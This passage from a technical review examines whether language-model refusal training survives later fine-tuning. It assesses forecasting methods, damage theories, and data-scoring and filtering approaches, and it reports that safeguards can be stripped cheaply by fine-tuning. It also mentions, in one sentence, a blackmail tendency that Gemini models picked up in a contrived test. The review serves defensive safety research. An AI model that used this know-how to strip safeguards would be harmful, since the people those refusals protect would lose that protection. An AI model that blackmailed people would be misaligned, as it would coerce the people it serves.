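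This may be why a model's resistance to random damage is a poor guide to its resistance to fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues describe earlier work in which chat models stayed safe after small random changes to their weights but not after fine-tuning. Protecting one location in a model may not be enough to preserve refusal. When Lee and colleagues kept harmful fine-tuning away from the layers where they could restore refusal, the models still lost nearly all their explicit refusals, except in some cases where the data contained only a few harmful examples.

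Fragility can also depend on properties that have nothing to do with the size of the mechanism. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how a small step of supervised fine-tuning changes S, the probability that a model gives a safe answer. Simplified to a single choice of the next word, their result is

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × (drive + rebound).

The drive is the pull of the new training data. The rebound is the model's tendency to move away from its current behaviour, and in the simplest case it equals

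−S × Σpᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σqⱼ²,

where the p's are the probabilities of different next words in safe answers and the q's are those in unsafe answers. The sum of the p's squares is largest when the model always chooses the same word. A model that refuses in a fixed phrase should therefore rebound more strongly than one that refuses in many ways, however many neurons are involved. Huang and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the diversity of the training data. Their derivation covers only small steps, and assumes that the way training examples influence one another stays fairly stable.

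More safety training may help less than one would expect. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that training a model back towards an earlier state is easier than training it forwards. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models in the same experiments that were trained on more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad examples.

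### When the model never learned to help

Both arguments assume that the model could help with a harmful request if it stopped refusing. If it never learned the necessary facts, as in *Deep Ignorance*, removing a thin refusal mechanism may do little to make it more helpful with that request. Because durability is defined in terms of harmful compliance, a model could be durable for some virology requests even though its refusals are fragile.

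A forecast about the refusal mechanism would miss this. The forecaster would have to ask what the model knows and how much training it would need to learn the rest.

### Refuting durability is easier than establishing it

A claim of durability covers every change in the set A, so one change that removes refusal refutes it, provided that the change falls within the stated limits and the measurement is sound. Even if refusal survives a hundred tested changes, another change in A could still remove it.

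A thin mechanism might suggest a change that would weaken refusal, and a tester could then try that change to settle the question. It is harder to show durability from an integrated mechanism, because the evidence would have to rule out every change in A, including those that work through other components. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the field still has no reliable way to certify that a model's safety will survive local fine-tuning.

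If A consists of ordinary customer jobs, a developer can test a random sample and estimate how often refusal weakens. That supports a claim about most jobs, which may be enough for some purposes. Random sampling can't support a claim of tamper resistance, because attackers don't choose their methods at random.

### How much should a "durable" forecast reassure a developer?

Even an accurate forecast can be wrong most of the times it is reassuring. As an illustration, suppose that a forecast says "durable" for 90% of durable models and for 10% of fragile ones. If p is the share of models that are durable, Bayes' theorem gives

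P(durable, given a "durable" forecast) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

The table applies this to 1,000 models.

| Durable models | Durable models forecast "durable" | Fragile models forecast "durable" | Chance that a "durable" forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 90% |

If the prior probability of durability is 10%, a "durable" forecast raises it to 50%, so a developer who relied on the forecast would still be wrong half the time. With a prior of 2%, the developer would be wrong about 84% of the time. A "fragile" forecast would be right about 99% of the time with a prior of 10%, but calling every model fragile would already be right 90% of the time.

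The prior depends on which changes are in A. None of Cao and colleagues' eight chat models kept its refusals across all five benign datasets, but seven kept theirs across the maths and medical ones. All 21 models failed in TamperBench, so even a 2% prior might be too high for its full range of attacks. A "durable" forecast could therefore be quite informative about narrow customer fine-tuning jobs, but it would need a much lower error rate to be useful for judging tamper resistance.

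### The missing quantity

Both arguments leave out how much it would cost to undo the behaviour. Let C be the cost of the cheapest change in A that raises harmful compliance above h while keeping general ability at or above g. Then

safety training is durable if and only if C > B,

where B is the budget. (If no such change exists, C is infinite.) Whether a mechanism is thin or integrated matters only if it affects C, and a forecaster would need evidence of how large the effect is. "Thin" and "integrated" have no units, while a budget might be in training steps, examples or dollars.

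Researchers have thought about safeguards in terms of cost since at least 2022, when *Self-Destructing Models*, an early proposal for models that resist harmful adaptation, described its aim as increasing the costs of harmful uses. The cost can be very low. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. Measuring that cost did not require knowing whether the model's refusal mechanism was thin or integrated.

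C also depends on A. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a limit of 5%, C is at most 200 steps if A includes training on Alpaca. If A includes only GSM8K, Cao and colleagues' runs show that C is more than 200 steps, but not how much more.

Any successful removal gives only an upper limit on C, because someone may later find a removal with a lower C. A claim of durability needs a lower limit, and to provide one, a mechanistic forecast would have to explain why every change in A below that limit must fail.

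## Can we predict which components safety training will rely on?

To forecast how long refusal will last, we need to know which components will produce it. The closest thing to a method for predicting this comes from Chen and colleagues, who estimate which parts of a model will matter after supervised fine-tuning. They wanted to make fine-tuning more effective by concentrating it on those parts, and did not study safety.

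*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, explains why they wanted a forecast. The team identified which components mattered for a task before fine-tuning, then trained only those. On arithmetic, this worked hardly any better than training the same number of random components. Training the components that mattered after an unrestricted run worked much better, but finding them requires doing the full run first.

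### From a trial run to a ranking

The method builds on attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each component contributes to an answer. Take the task from Chhabra and colleagues' experiments, in which a model has to say that Mark gave flowers to Rebecca. A researcher runs the model once on the original sentence and once on a corrupted version with different names, and records each component's activity *a* both times. The researcher also calculates how sensitive an output *f*, such as the score for "Rebecca", is to small changes in *a*. The component's attribution score is

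E = (*a* on the clean sentence − *a* on the corrupted one) × ∂f/∂a.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all components at once, but this method assumes that the output responds linearly to each component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that the assumption fails for this name-completion task in Pythia-410M, a small language model, although it holds well for the same task in GPT-2. An accurate forecast of E could therefore still be wrong about what a component does.

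To predict E after fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues do a trial run, which is one pass through a random 1% of the training data at 1% of the planned learning rate. This moves the weights from θ to θ + Δθ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope there, gives the effect on a component's score:

E(θ + Δθ) ≈ E(θ) + S(θ) · Δθ.

S(θ) is the gradient of the score, so it describes how the score responds to changes in the weights. The researchers then assume that the full run will continue in the same direction for K times the distance. Their final formula is

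E(after fine-tuning) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ.

E(θ) is the component's present score and KΔθ is the predicted total change in the weights. The bracket and the ½ average the slope at the two ends of that change, because the slope may differ by the end. Calculating the slopes exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so the researchers approximate the second derivatives using the difference between the trial model's gradients and the original's. They repeat the calculation for ten random values of K, average the results and rank the components.

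If the slope stays constant, the predicted score is the present score plus K times the change during the trial run. Suppose component X has a score of 0.5 that the trial run does not change, and component Y has a score of 0.1 that the trial run raises by 0.02. X ranks higher when K = 10, because Y's predicted score is only 0.3, but Y ranks higher when K = 50, because its predicted score is 1.1.

Real rankings seem closer to the second case. Even for the top-ranked components, the present score was at most a tenth the size of the extrapolated term. The ranking therefore mostly reflects which scores the trial run changed rather than which components matter now.

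### Better fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues mainly tested the method on Mistral-7B, using language-understanding tasks, true-or-false logic puzzles and multiple-choice arithmetic. In one version, they ranked individual weights (which they call neurons), trained the top 20% and froze the rest. The table compares this version with other ways of choosing what to train.

| What they trained | Logic accuracy (%) | Arithmetic accuracy (%) |
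|---|---|---|
| All weights | 69 | 16 |
| Random weights | 88 | 44 |
| Top weights before training | 87 | 56 |
| Top weights after the trial run | 93 | 87 |
| Top weights according to the forecast | 99 | 99 |

A second version ranked whole weight matrices and gave the higher-ranked ones more capacity to change. It reached 100% on both tasks. The choice of weights mattered much less for language understanding, where all five strategies scored within about two points of each other. The method also did best on harder arithmetic in two larger models, LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B.

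None of the tasks involved refusal, and every answer was a single token, such as "Yes" or an option letter. A researcher could apply the method to the first word of a longer answer, but would miss anything that depends on later words, such as whether a model that begins with a warning can then help anyway.

The gains are also only indirect evidence that the forecasts were right. Training randomly chosen weights raised arithmetic accuracy from 16% to 44%, so some of the benefit comes from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

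### Did the forecasts match the finished model?

Chen and colleagues made the direct comparison in an appendix. They fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks, found the 50 highest-scoring components in each finished model, and checked how many of them each method had picked. The table gives the percentages for whole weight matrices.

| Task | Scores before training | Scores after the trial run | Forecast |
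|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating an earlier pattern | 22 | 18 | 28 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Completing a name | 20 | 22 | 32 |
| Completing code documentation | 24 | 22 | 28 |

The forecasts identified 14 to 18 of the 50 components, compared with 9 to 12 for the scores before training. Guessing would identify one or two, since the ranking included more than 2,000 components. For individual weights, the forecasts identified 15 to 17. The forecasts therefore contain information about the finished model, but they missed about two thirds of their targets.

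We can't tell how bad that is because Chen and colleagues do not report how well two rankings of the same finished model agree. If two such rankings share only 20 of their top 50 components, a forecast that correctly picks 16 of the 50 is close to the best possible.

Scores after the trial run (middle column) matched the finished models no better than scores before training, even though using them had made arithmetic training far more successful in the earlier results. The tasks were different, but the results suggest that a method can improve fine-tuning without being better at locating the final mechanism.

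The researchers also used the fully fine-tuned models to choose their settings, so these comparisons were not quite forecasts. They looked for a suitable range for K by measuring which values gave the best overlap with the fully fine-tuned model. The best values were between 0 and 10 for tasks the model could already do fairly well, and between 10 and 80 for tasks where its performance started near zero. They chose the size of the trial run the same way, using the name task. They later trained a small predictor to choose K without a search, and it did about as well on three tasks, but training it also required overlaps with finished models.

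For refusal, the right range is hard to guess. Pretrained models already refuse some harmful requests, so they are neither beginners nor competent.

### From a ranking to a verdict

Chen and colleagues predict which components will matter, but not whether fine-tuning will reuse or replace a mechanism. A forecaster could try to get there by comparing the set of components that matter now, N, with the set predicted to matter later, P:

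overlap = (number in both sets) / (number in either set).

High overlap would suggest reuse and low overlap would suggest replacement, but an inaccurate forecast also produces low overlap. Suppose that fine-tuning leaves the 50 most important components exactly as they were, and that the forecast identifies 16 of them, about as many as in the tests above. The overlap is then 16/84, or 19%, which wrongly suggests replacement. The formula also biases forecasts toward low overlap, because a component that matters now and will still matter later drops down the ranking if its score isn't changing.

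Examining the finished model removes the forecasting error, but two searches of the same model can still find different neurons. Suppose each search finds a refusal circuit of 1,000 neurons, and two searches of the original model share 413 of them, matching the 26% overlap that Yu and colleagues found. After fine-tuning, a new search shares 400 neurons with the first, an overlap of 25%. The new search therefore misses 600 of the first circuit's neurons, but 587 would have differed without any training, so most of the difference can't be attributed to training.

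The choice of attribution method can matter even more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used two attribution methods to find circuits for the same tasks in the same models. The two methods' circuits overlapped by 23% on average, whereas circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Someone who used one method before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could easily conclude that the model had changed when the difference came from the methods.

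### What to compare an overlap with

The control follows from treating each search as a random draw from all the circuits that the method could have found. Let W₀ be the average overlap between two searches of the original model, W₁ the same for the fine-tuned model, and B the average overlap between one search of each. If fine-tuning has not changed which circuits the method can find, or how often it finds them, comparing "before" with "after" is the same as comparing "before" with "before". So B = W₀ = W₁, and the evidence of change is the gap

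G = (W₀ + W₁)/2 − B.

Researchers need to repeat the search on both models because fine-tuning can change how consistent the results are. If fine-tuning strengthens one of many refusal circuits until every search finds it, W₁ rises to 100% while B stays near W₀. A researcher who compared B only with W₀ would see no change.

All the searches also have to use the same method, circuit size and starting point, but the prompts should vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures how much the circuit changes when researchers draw a new sample.

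High overlap needs a control too. Li and Subramani found that disabling one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks often damaged other tasks about as much, because the circuits consisted largely of the same general-purpose components. Two refusal circuits could share these components without sharing anything specific to refusal. If F is the overlap with circuits for unrelated behaviours and W is the average of W₀ and W₁, a simple reuse score is

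(B − F) / (W − F).

The score is 1 when the circuits found before and after training are as similar as those found by repeated searches of one model, and 0 when they are no more similar than circuits for unrelated behaviours. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the 26% and 56%, which come from the experiments above.

| Situation | Repeated searches (W) | Unrelated behaviours (F) | Before and after (B) | Reuse score |
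|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy search | 26% | 1% | 25% | 0.96 |
| Consistent search | 95% | 1% | 25% | 0.26 |
| Many general-purpose components | 90% | 56% | 60% | 0.12 |

The first two rows both have 25% overlap, which suggests reuse in the first and replacement in the second. The third row has the highest overlap but the lowest score.

More consistent searches would make the score easier to interpret. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method whose circuits vary less between samples of prompts, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits from repeated runs on image classifiers overlap by more than 95%. But a method can be consistent because it always picks the same one of several working circuits, and it then misses the others.

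Circuits can differ measurably and still do much the same thing, so even a well-controlled gap in overlap does not establish replacement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a task that involved copying a word from earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. Circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped by 39% to 80%, depending on the model. Overlap between frequency groups was 1 to 3 percentage points lower, a statistically clear gap in every model. But when the researchers took the connections found only for one group and added them to a shared core, those connections helped with the other groups 81% to 97% as much as with their own.

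The equivalent test for refusal is whether the old circuit still produces refusals in the fine-tuned model, and whether disabling it stops them. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using small models trained to follow two rules with different components. A test for replacement needs a similar check. One candidate for it is the compiled letter-counting model that Jain and colleagues retrained at a high learning rate, because its original mechanism was known exactly.

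The forecaster should also apply the method to training runs that are known to have left a mechanism in place, and measure how often it wrongly predicts that the mechanism will be replaced. This additional control is needed because repeated searches do not measure forecasting error.

### How far can a small update be extrapolated?

Chen and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that training moves the weights in a fixed direction, but the formula needs a slightly weaker assumption. Because S is the gradient of the score, the total change in a score depends only on where the weights start and finish. Training can therefore take a winding path, as long as the final weights are close to θ + KΔθ and the slopes at the two ends are representative of the slopes between them.

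The weights probably don't end up there. The full run made three passes through all the data, so with the same batch size it took 300 times as many steps as the trial run, at 100 times the learning rate. If every step had pointed the same way, the weights would have moved about 30,000 times as far as they did in the trial run. A path that doubles back would end closer to the start, but the best values of K were 80 or less. K seems to be a setting that happens to produce good rankings more than an estimate of how far training moves the weights.

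Longer extrapolation also magnifies any error in direction. If the trial update points 10° away from the finished model, the prediction misses to the side by K × sin 10° times the length of that update, or about 14 times its length when K is 80.

Straight-line extrapolation has worked better for reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's path during training. The line typically explained about 80% of the variation in reinforcement learning, but only about 40% in supervised fine-tuning of the same model. They attribute the difference to noisy rewards, whose effects largely cancel out and leave a steady drift. Consistent with this, adding noise to supervised training made its paths straighter. Chen and colleagues' method was designed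 for supervised fine-tuning, where the straight line fits worse.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, used this regularity to skip most of a training run. They observed the first 15% to 20% of the steps, found the main direction of change in each weight matrix, and extrapolated from it. On a maths test, the extrapolated versions of three Qwen models matched the fully trained ones or scored within about a point of them. This method observes much more of the training run than Chen and colleagues' trial run, which covers about 0.3% of the steps.

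Extrapolation eventually failed in reinforcement learning too. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the first 300 steps, performance peaked at around step 900 and then declined. Alternating between extrapolation and real training kept the errors smaller. Both groups judged their predictions mainly by performance on maths and coding, rather than by whether the predicted model used the same components as the real one. Neither group tested training that rewards models for refusing harmful requests.

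Even if the weights moved in a straight line, the refusal mechanism might not change at a steady rate. In Cao and colleagues' runs where refusal weakened, retention at the template's last token halved from 1 to 0.5 in the first 25 of 200 steps. A linear forecast from those steps would have put it at −3 by the end, but it finished at 0.45.

Safety training that combines several stages is harder still. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning use different data and objectives, so each has its own direction. With three stages, the extrapolated weights would be

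θ + K₁Δ₁ + K₂Δ₂ + K₃Δ₃,

but the forecaster has to measure Δ₂ on the model that the first stage produces, which doesn't exist yet. Using the extrapolated model instead carries its errors into the next stage. Even differences too small to show up in behavioural tests can matter at the next stage, as in Lu and colleagues' DPO experiment. A developer could instead do a new trial run at the start of each stage, but would then learn what the last stage is likely to change only after paying for the earlier ones.

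## Can we predict whether later fine-tuning will weaken refusal?

A forecaster who has the safety-trained model can examine the fine-tuning data and estimate how it will affect refusal without identifying which components will matter after fine-tuning.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer an ambitious theory of why training on maths problems or everyday instructions often weakens refusal. Refusal seems to depend strongly on only a few of the directions in which training could move a model's weights. Because a model has billions of weights, an update unrelated to safety should almost always miss those directions. They argue that training does miss them at first, but then curves towards them.

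### How training could curve into refusal

Springer and colleagues define the damage D as the fall in the average log-probability that a model gives to the answers its developer wants, such as refusals. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that the safety-trained model already gives those answers with exactly the intended probabilities. For a small change in the weights Δθ, the damage is then about

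D ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

The Fisher matrix F describes how sensitive the model's answers are to a small move in each direction. Moving a distance s in a direction with sensitivity λ does ½λs² of damage, so doubling the distance quadruples the damage. The directions with the largest λ form the sensitive subspace.

The theory applies when three conditions hold:

1. A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity.
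2. The first steps of fine-tuning hardly move the weights in those directions.
3. The fine-tuning loss is curved in a way that turns later steps towards them.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t (roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the weights have moved by

−t g + ½t² H g + (terms of order t³).

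The term −t g is the initial direction of training, which has no component in the sensitive subspace. The term with H describes how that direction changes during training, and it does have a component there, so movement into the subspace grows as t². Damage grows as the square of that movement, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the predicted damage by 16. If training had pointed into the subspace from the start, damage would grow as t², and doubling the time would multiply it by 4.

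A made-up model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose refusal depends only on w₁, with damage ½w₁², and the fine-tuning loss is −w₂ − w₁w₂. Both weights start at zero. At first, training raises only w₂. But once w₂ is above zero, raising w₁ lowers the loss, so training starts to raise w₁ too. After a short time t, w₂ is about t and w₁ is about ½t², so the damage is about t⁴/8.

### Does the fourth-power law follow?

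The formula for D is an approximation, and its error can be as large as some multiple of the cube of the total movement. Most of that movement is in insensitive directions and grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³. For small t, this is larger than t⁴: ten times as large at t = 0.1, and a hundred times at t = 0.01. What the proof actually establishes is that damage is at least

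[a multiple of t⁴] − [a multiple of t³],

which is negative when t is small and so guarantees nothing. In their appendix, Springer and colleagues write down the cubic term and then conclude that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴, without showing why they can drop it. The term is still there in the two later appendices, which relax some of the assumptions.

Part of this gap can be closed. Under the simplifying assumption, D equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. A cubic term changes sign when the direction of movement reverses, so in a direction with no sensitivity, a nonzero cubic term would make D negative on one side. The cubic term must therefore be zero in any such direction.

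But other terms of order t⁴ remain, and they can cancel the predicted damage. Suppose that refusal in the two-weight model depends on w₁ − ½w₂² instead of w₁ alone, with damage ½(w₁ − ½w₂²)². At the start only w₁ matters, so all three conditions still hold and the theory still predicts damage of about t⁴/8. Training again takes w₂ to about t and w₁ to about ½t². But the sensitive direction turns as the weights change, so w₁ − ½w₂² is about ½t² − ½t² = 0, and refusal hardly changes.

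Springer and colleagues also consider sensitive directions that rotate. They require the drift into the subspace to be faster than the rotation, which rules out this example. But this requirement is in addition to their three conditions, and the cubic term remains in this version of the proof too. Their claim that damage is "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions is stronger than the mathematics supports.

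*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* provides some separate support for the idea that curvature matters. It describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then resumed training on pretraining data. They split each step's effect on the fine-tuned behaviour into a part due to slope and a part due to curvature. The curvature part mattered more when the earlier fine-tuning had used a higher proportion of fine-tuning data.

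The fourth-power law remains untested, because Springer and colleagues did not measure damage at successive times. In Cao and colleagues' benign runs, about two fifths of the rise in harmful compliance came in the first eighth of training. If damage had followed a fourth-power law throughout, only (1/8)⁴ of it, or one part in 4,096, would have occurred by then. This doesn't refute the law, which covers only the beginning of training and concerns log-probabilities, but it suggests that the law would stop being useful within the first few dozen steps.

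A forecaster would also need to know how strongly training turns towards the sensitive subspace. Springer and colleagues suggest estimating this before training, but think the necessary curvature calculation takes too much compute for now. It may be more practical than they think, because the theory needs only the product H g, not the whole of the enormous matrix H. H g is roughly how much the gradient changes after a small step along g, so two gradients are enough to estimate it, although the estimate may be noisy.

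### A score that needs the finished model

For their experiments, Springer and colleagues used a simpler quantity, the overlap score. It takes the change ΔW that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, compresses it to 4,096 numbers, and calculates

overlap = ΔWᵀ F ΔW,

where F is now the Fisher matrix for the compressed weights. A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights a long way in directions to which safe answers are sensitive.

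The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the fine-tuning dataset and a Fisher matrix calculated beforehand. But the score also depends on ΔW, the change in the model's weights, which is taken from a model that has already been fine-tuned. A developer can therefore compute the score before testing the finished model's refusals, but not before deciding whether to start the run. A short trial run could supply an estimate of ΔW, but that would be a different method and would need its own test.

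The experiments covered two small chat models and seven datasets. The researchers trained either all the weights or only small added matrices, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less computing power. An automated grader then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
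|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| GSM8K, 100 random problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected as risky | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
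| Harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was clearly higher for the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice than for the ordinary datasets. But it did not stand out for the Alpaca examples selected as risky, even though they did about as much damage as the bad advice. This matters because a provider can screen out bad medical advice by reading it, while the risky Alpaca examples look like any others.

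The score also did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes the model's main weight directions and so makes the original Fisher matrix less reliable, or that the damage from LoRA depends more on curvature, which the score leaves out.

Fine-tuning does not always do measurable damage. In the Llama model, harmfulness was 1.11 before LoRA training on the summaries and the maths problems, and 1.10 after. The evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers estimated F from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributes one gradient, as in their definition, at most 100 of the 4,096 directions can have any sensitivity, whatever the model.

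### A pull towards the model's past

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes a different geometry, in which a model's earlier training determines the direction of damage. The long early phases of training create dominant patterns of behaviour, and safety training moves the model only a short distance from them. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, tends to move the model part of the way back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) described a similar tendency.

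The paper defines a reversion direction from the training history and compares it with how a model's internal states move during fine-tuning. In the main experiments, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions, but that threshold is easy to exceed because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given direction.

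An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss of performance on the new task, so movement in this direction seems to cause some of the damage. The paper does not claim that this is the only direction that matters for safety.

A forecaster who uses the direction would need information about the model's earlier training, probably including a checkpoint from before safety training. Developers have this for their own models, but an outside evaluator may not. If nearly every fine-tuning run moves a model towards an earlier state, a developer also cannot use the direction alone to tell that Alpaca is dangerous and GSM8K is not. The amount of movement would have to differ between datasets, and the forecaster would have to predict it.

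### Does similar data do more damage?

Other researchers try to predict damage from the training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that refusals are fragile when the fine-tuning data resemble the safety training data. They reason that a model that learns safety from a narrow range of examples will overfit to that range, and that further training on similar material will then disturb what it learned.

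To test this, they trained a series of chat models from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, using the same general instructions but different selections from 7,774 safety examples. For each later task, they ranked the safety examples by how closely their internal representations matched the task's, then used the most similar, the least similar or a random set. After safety training, they fine-tuned each model on the task. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

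| Later fine-tuning | 5,000 most similar | 5,000 least similar | 1,000 most similar | 1,000 random | 1,000 least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 list-style examples | 74.3 | 71.7 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 67.0 | 69.7 | 76.7 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 64.0 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 | 32.3 |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 | 29.7 |

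The least similar safety data did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but usually by only a few points. The percentages are all multiples of a third of a point, so each may come from about 300 answers. If so, chance alone could produce differences of around four points. In one case the randomly selected data did worst, which a simple effect of similarity can't explain.

Any two sets of 5,000 drawn from the 7,774 examples also share at least 2,226, and this overlap may have hidden part of the effect. Even so, the amount of safety data mattered more. Using all of it gave the lowest rate in every row, although it included the most similar examples.

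The largest difference Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.3 points, comes from a setting where they also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data during fine-tuning, so it measures how well similarity works alongside another defence.

Springer and colleagues take the opposite view, describing damage as task-dependent and "not similarity based". They cite as part of their evidence another paper by Hsiung and colleagues, which they say found that the usual measures predict a task's effect poorly.

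The two sides partly mean different things by similarity. Hsiung and colleagues compare new data with safety-training data. Springer and colleagues also cite work that selected dangerous examples from benign datasets by comparing their gradients with those of harmful data. These examples may not look harmful, but they push the weights in similar directions to harmful data, which is arguably a kind of similarity too. Evidence that surface resemblance is a poor guide therefore doesn't rule out predictors that compare internal states or gradients.

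Disagreement remains about whether comparing fine-tuning data with safety-training data is useful. Hsiung and colleagues held the later task fixed and changed the safety data. A company that offers fine-tuning has one finished model and many customer datasets, and their experiment does not show that similarity would rank those datasets correctly. Fine-tuning on 100 GSM8K problems also did far more damage to Springer and colleagues' Qwen model than to their Llama model. Similarity could explain this only if the two models' safety data differed in the right way, and developers seldom publish those data. Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping safety data private to hinder attackers, but this would also prevent outsiders from checking a forecast based on them.

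### Scoring individual examples

A dataset can contain a few dangerous examples and many harmless ones, so some methods give each example its own score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, use two reference copies of the model, one trained to be safer and one trained to be harmful. The changes in their weights give a safety direction and a danger direction. The method then works out how a single training step on each example would move the weights, and calculates

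risk = cosine similarity(step, danger direction) − cosine similarity(step, safety direction),

summed over the model's weight matrices. If the cosine similarities are replaced by plain inner products, the score has a simple interpretation. An example is risky to the extent that the harmful copy finds its answer more likely than the safe copy does.

This calculation happens before fine-tuning and requires the new data, the original model and the two copies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three models and two datasets. They report that the scores remained useful for models of other designs and sizes, and when they switched from LoRA to training all the weights.

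Measurements during training show why adding up the scores would not give the amount of damage. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 benign examples, its weights drifted quickly in the danger direction while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1, so the same amount of drift did much more harm later in training. A sum of scores might still rank datasets correctly, but a developer would also have to know how much drift the model can tolerate.

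*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores training examples by their effect on a model's internal states. The method takes the average internal state when the model gives harmful answers and subtracts the average when it refuses the same requests. This gives a compliance direction, and an example is scored as risky if it shifts the model's states that way. The idea is the same as a persona vector, which is a direction in a model's internal states that corresponds to a character trait such as sycophancy.

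DataShield needs only the new data and some harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. It doesn't need a second model or a trial run. It automatically picks a layer where harmful answers and refusals are far apart along the compliance direction relative to the spread within each group. On three Llama and Qwen models, fine-tuning on high-scoring subsets of Alpaca and Dolly (another public instruction dataset) weakened safety much more than fine-tuning on low-scoring ones. Like Cao and colleagues, the researchers found that fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They attribute the damage to a greater general tendency to comply.

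Answer length complicates both methods. The riskiest examples in DataShield tended to have longer answers, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues had to adjust for the size of each step because short answers were receiving high scores. A useful control would be to rank examples by length alone and see how much of the predictive power remains.

Springer and colleagues' results table includes a small independent test of example scoring. Other researchers had selected the 100 risky Alpaca examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not one of the two models in the table. The risky examples did more damage than random ones in three of the four columns, by a wide margin in one. In the Llama model trained with LoRA, they did slightly less (1.18 compared with 1.31). Scores can evidently carry over to models that weren't used in the selection, but changing the training method can remove the advantage.

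### Can a developer remove what the score finds?

Removing high-scoring examples works badly for many behaviours, even though it should prevent the damage if the score correctly identifies the cause. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models pick up in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping certain prompts from the training data did not remove these two traits, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did. The traits had apparently spread through the answers in ways that the filters couldn't detect.

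Refusal may be an exception. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* examines the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo and reports that refusal was the only behaviour it found that filtering could change. Probes and language-model judges were the best ways to find the training examples responsible.

*Predictive Data Debugging* presents Goodfire's method for predicting which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress. According to Ai2, which develops Olmo, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, applied the method to the preference data for Olmo 3. Training on these data made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, particularly ones framed as fiction or hypotheticals. Goodfire traced part of the change to examples in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not.

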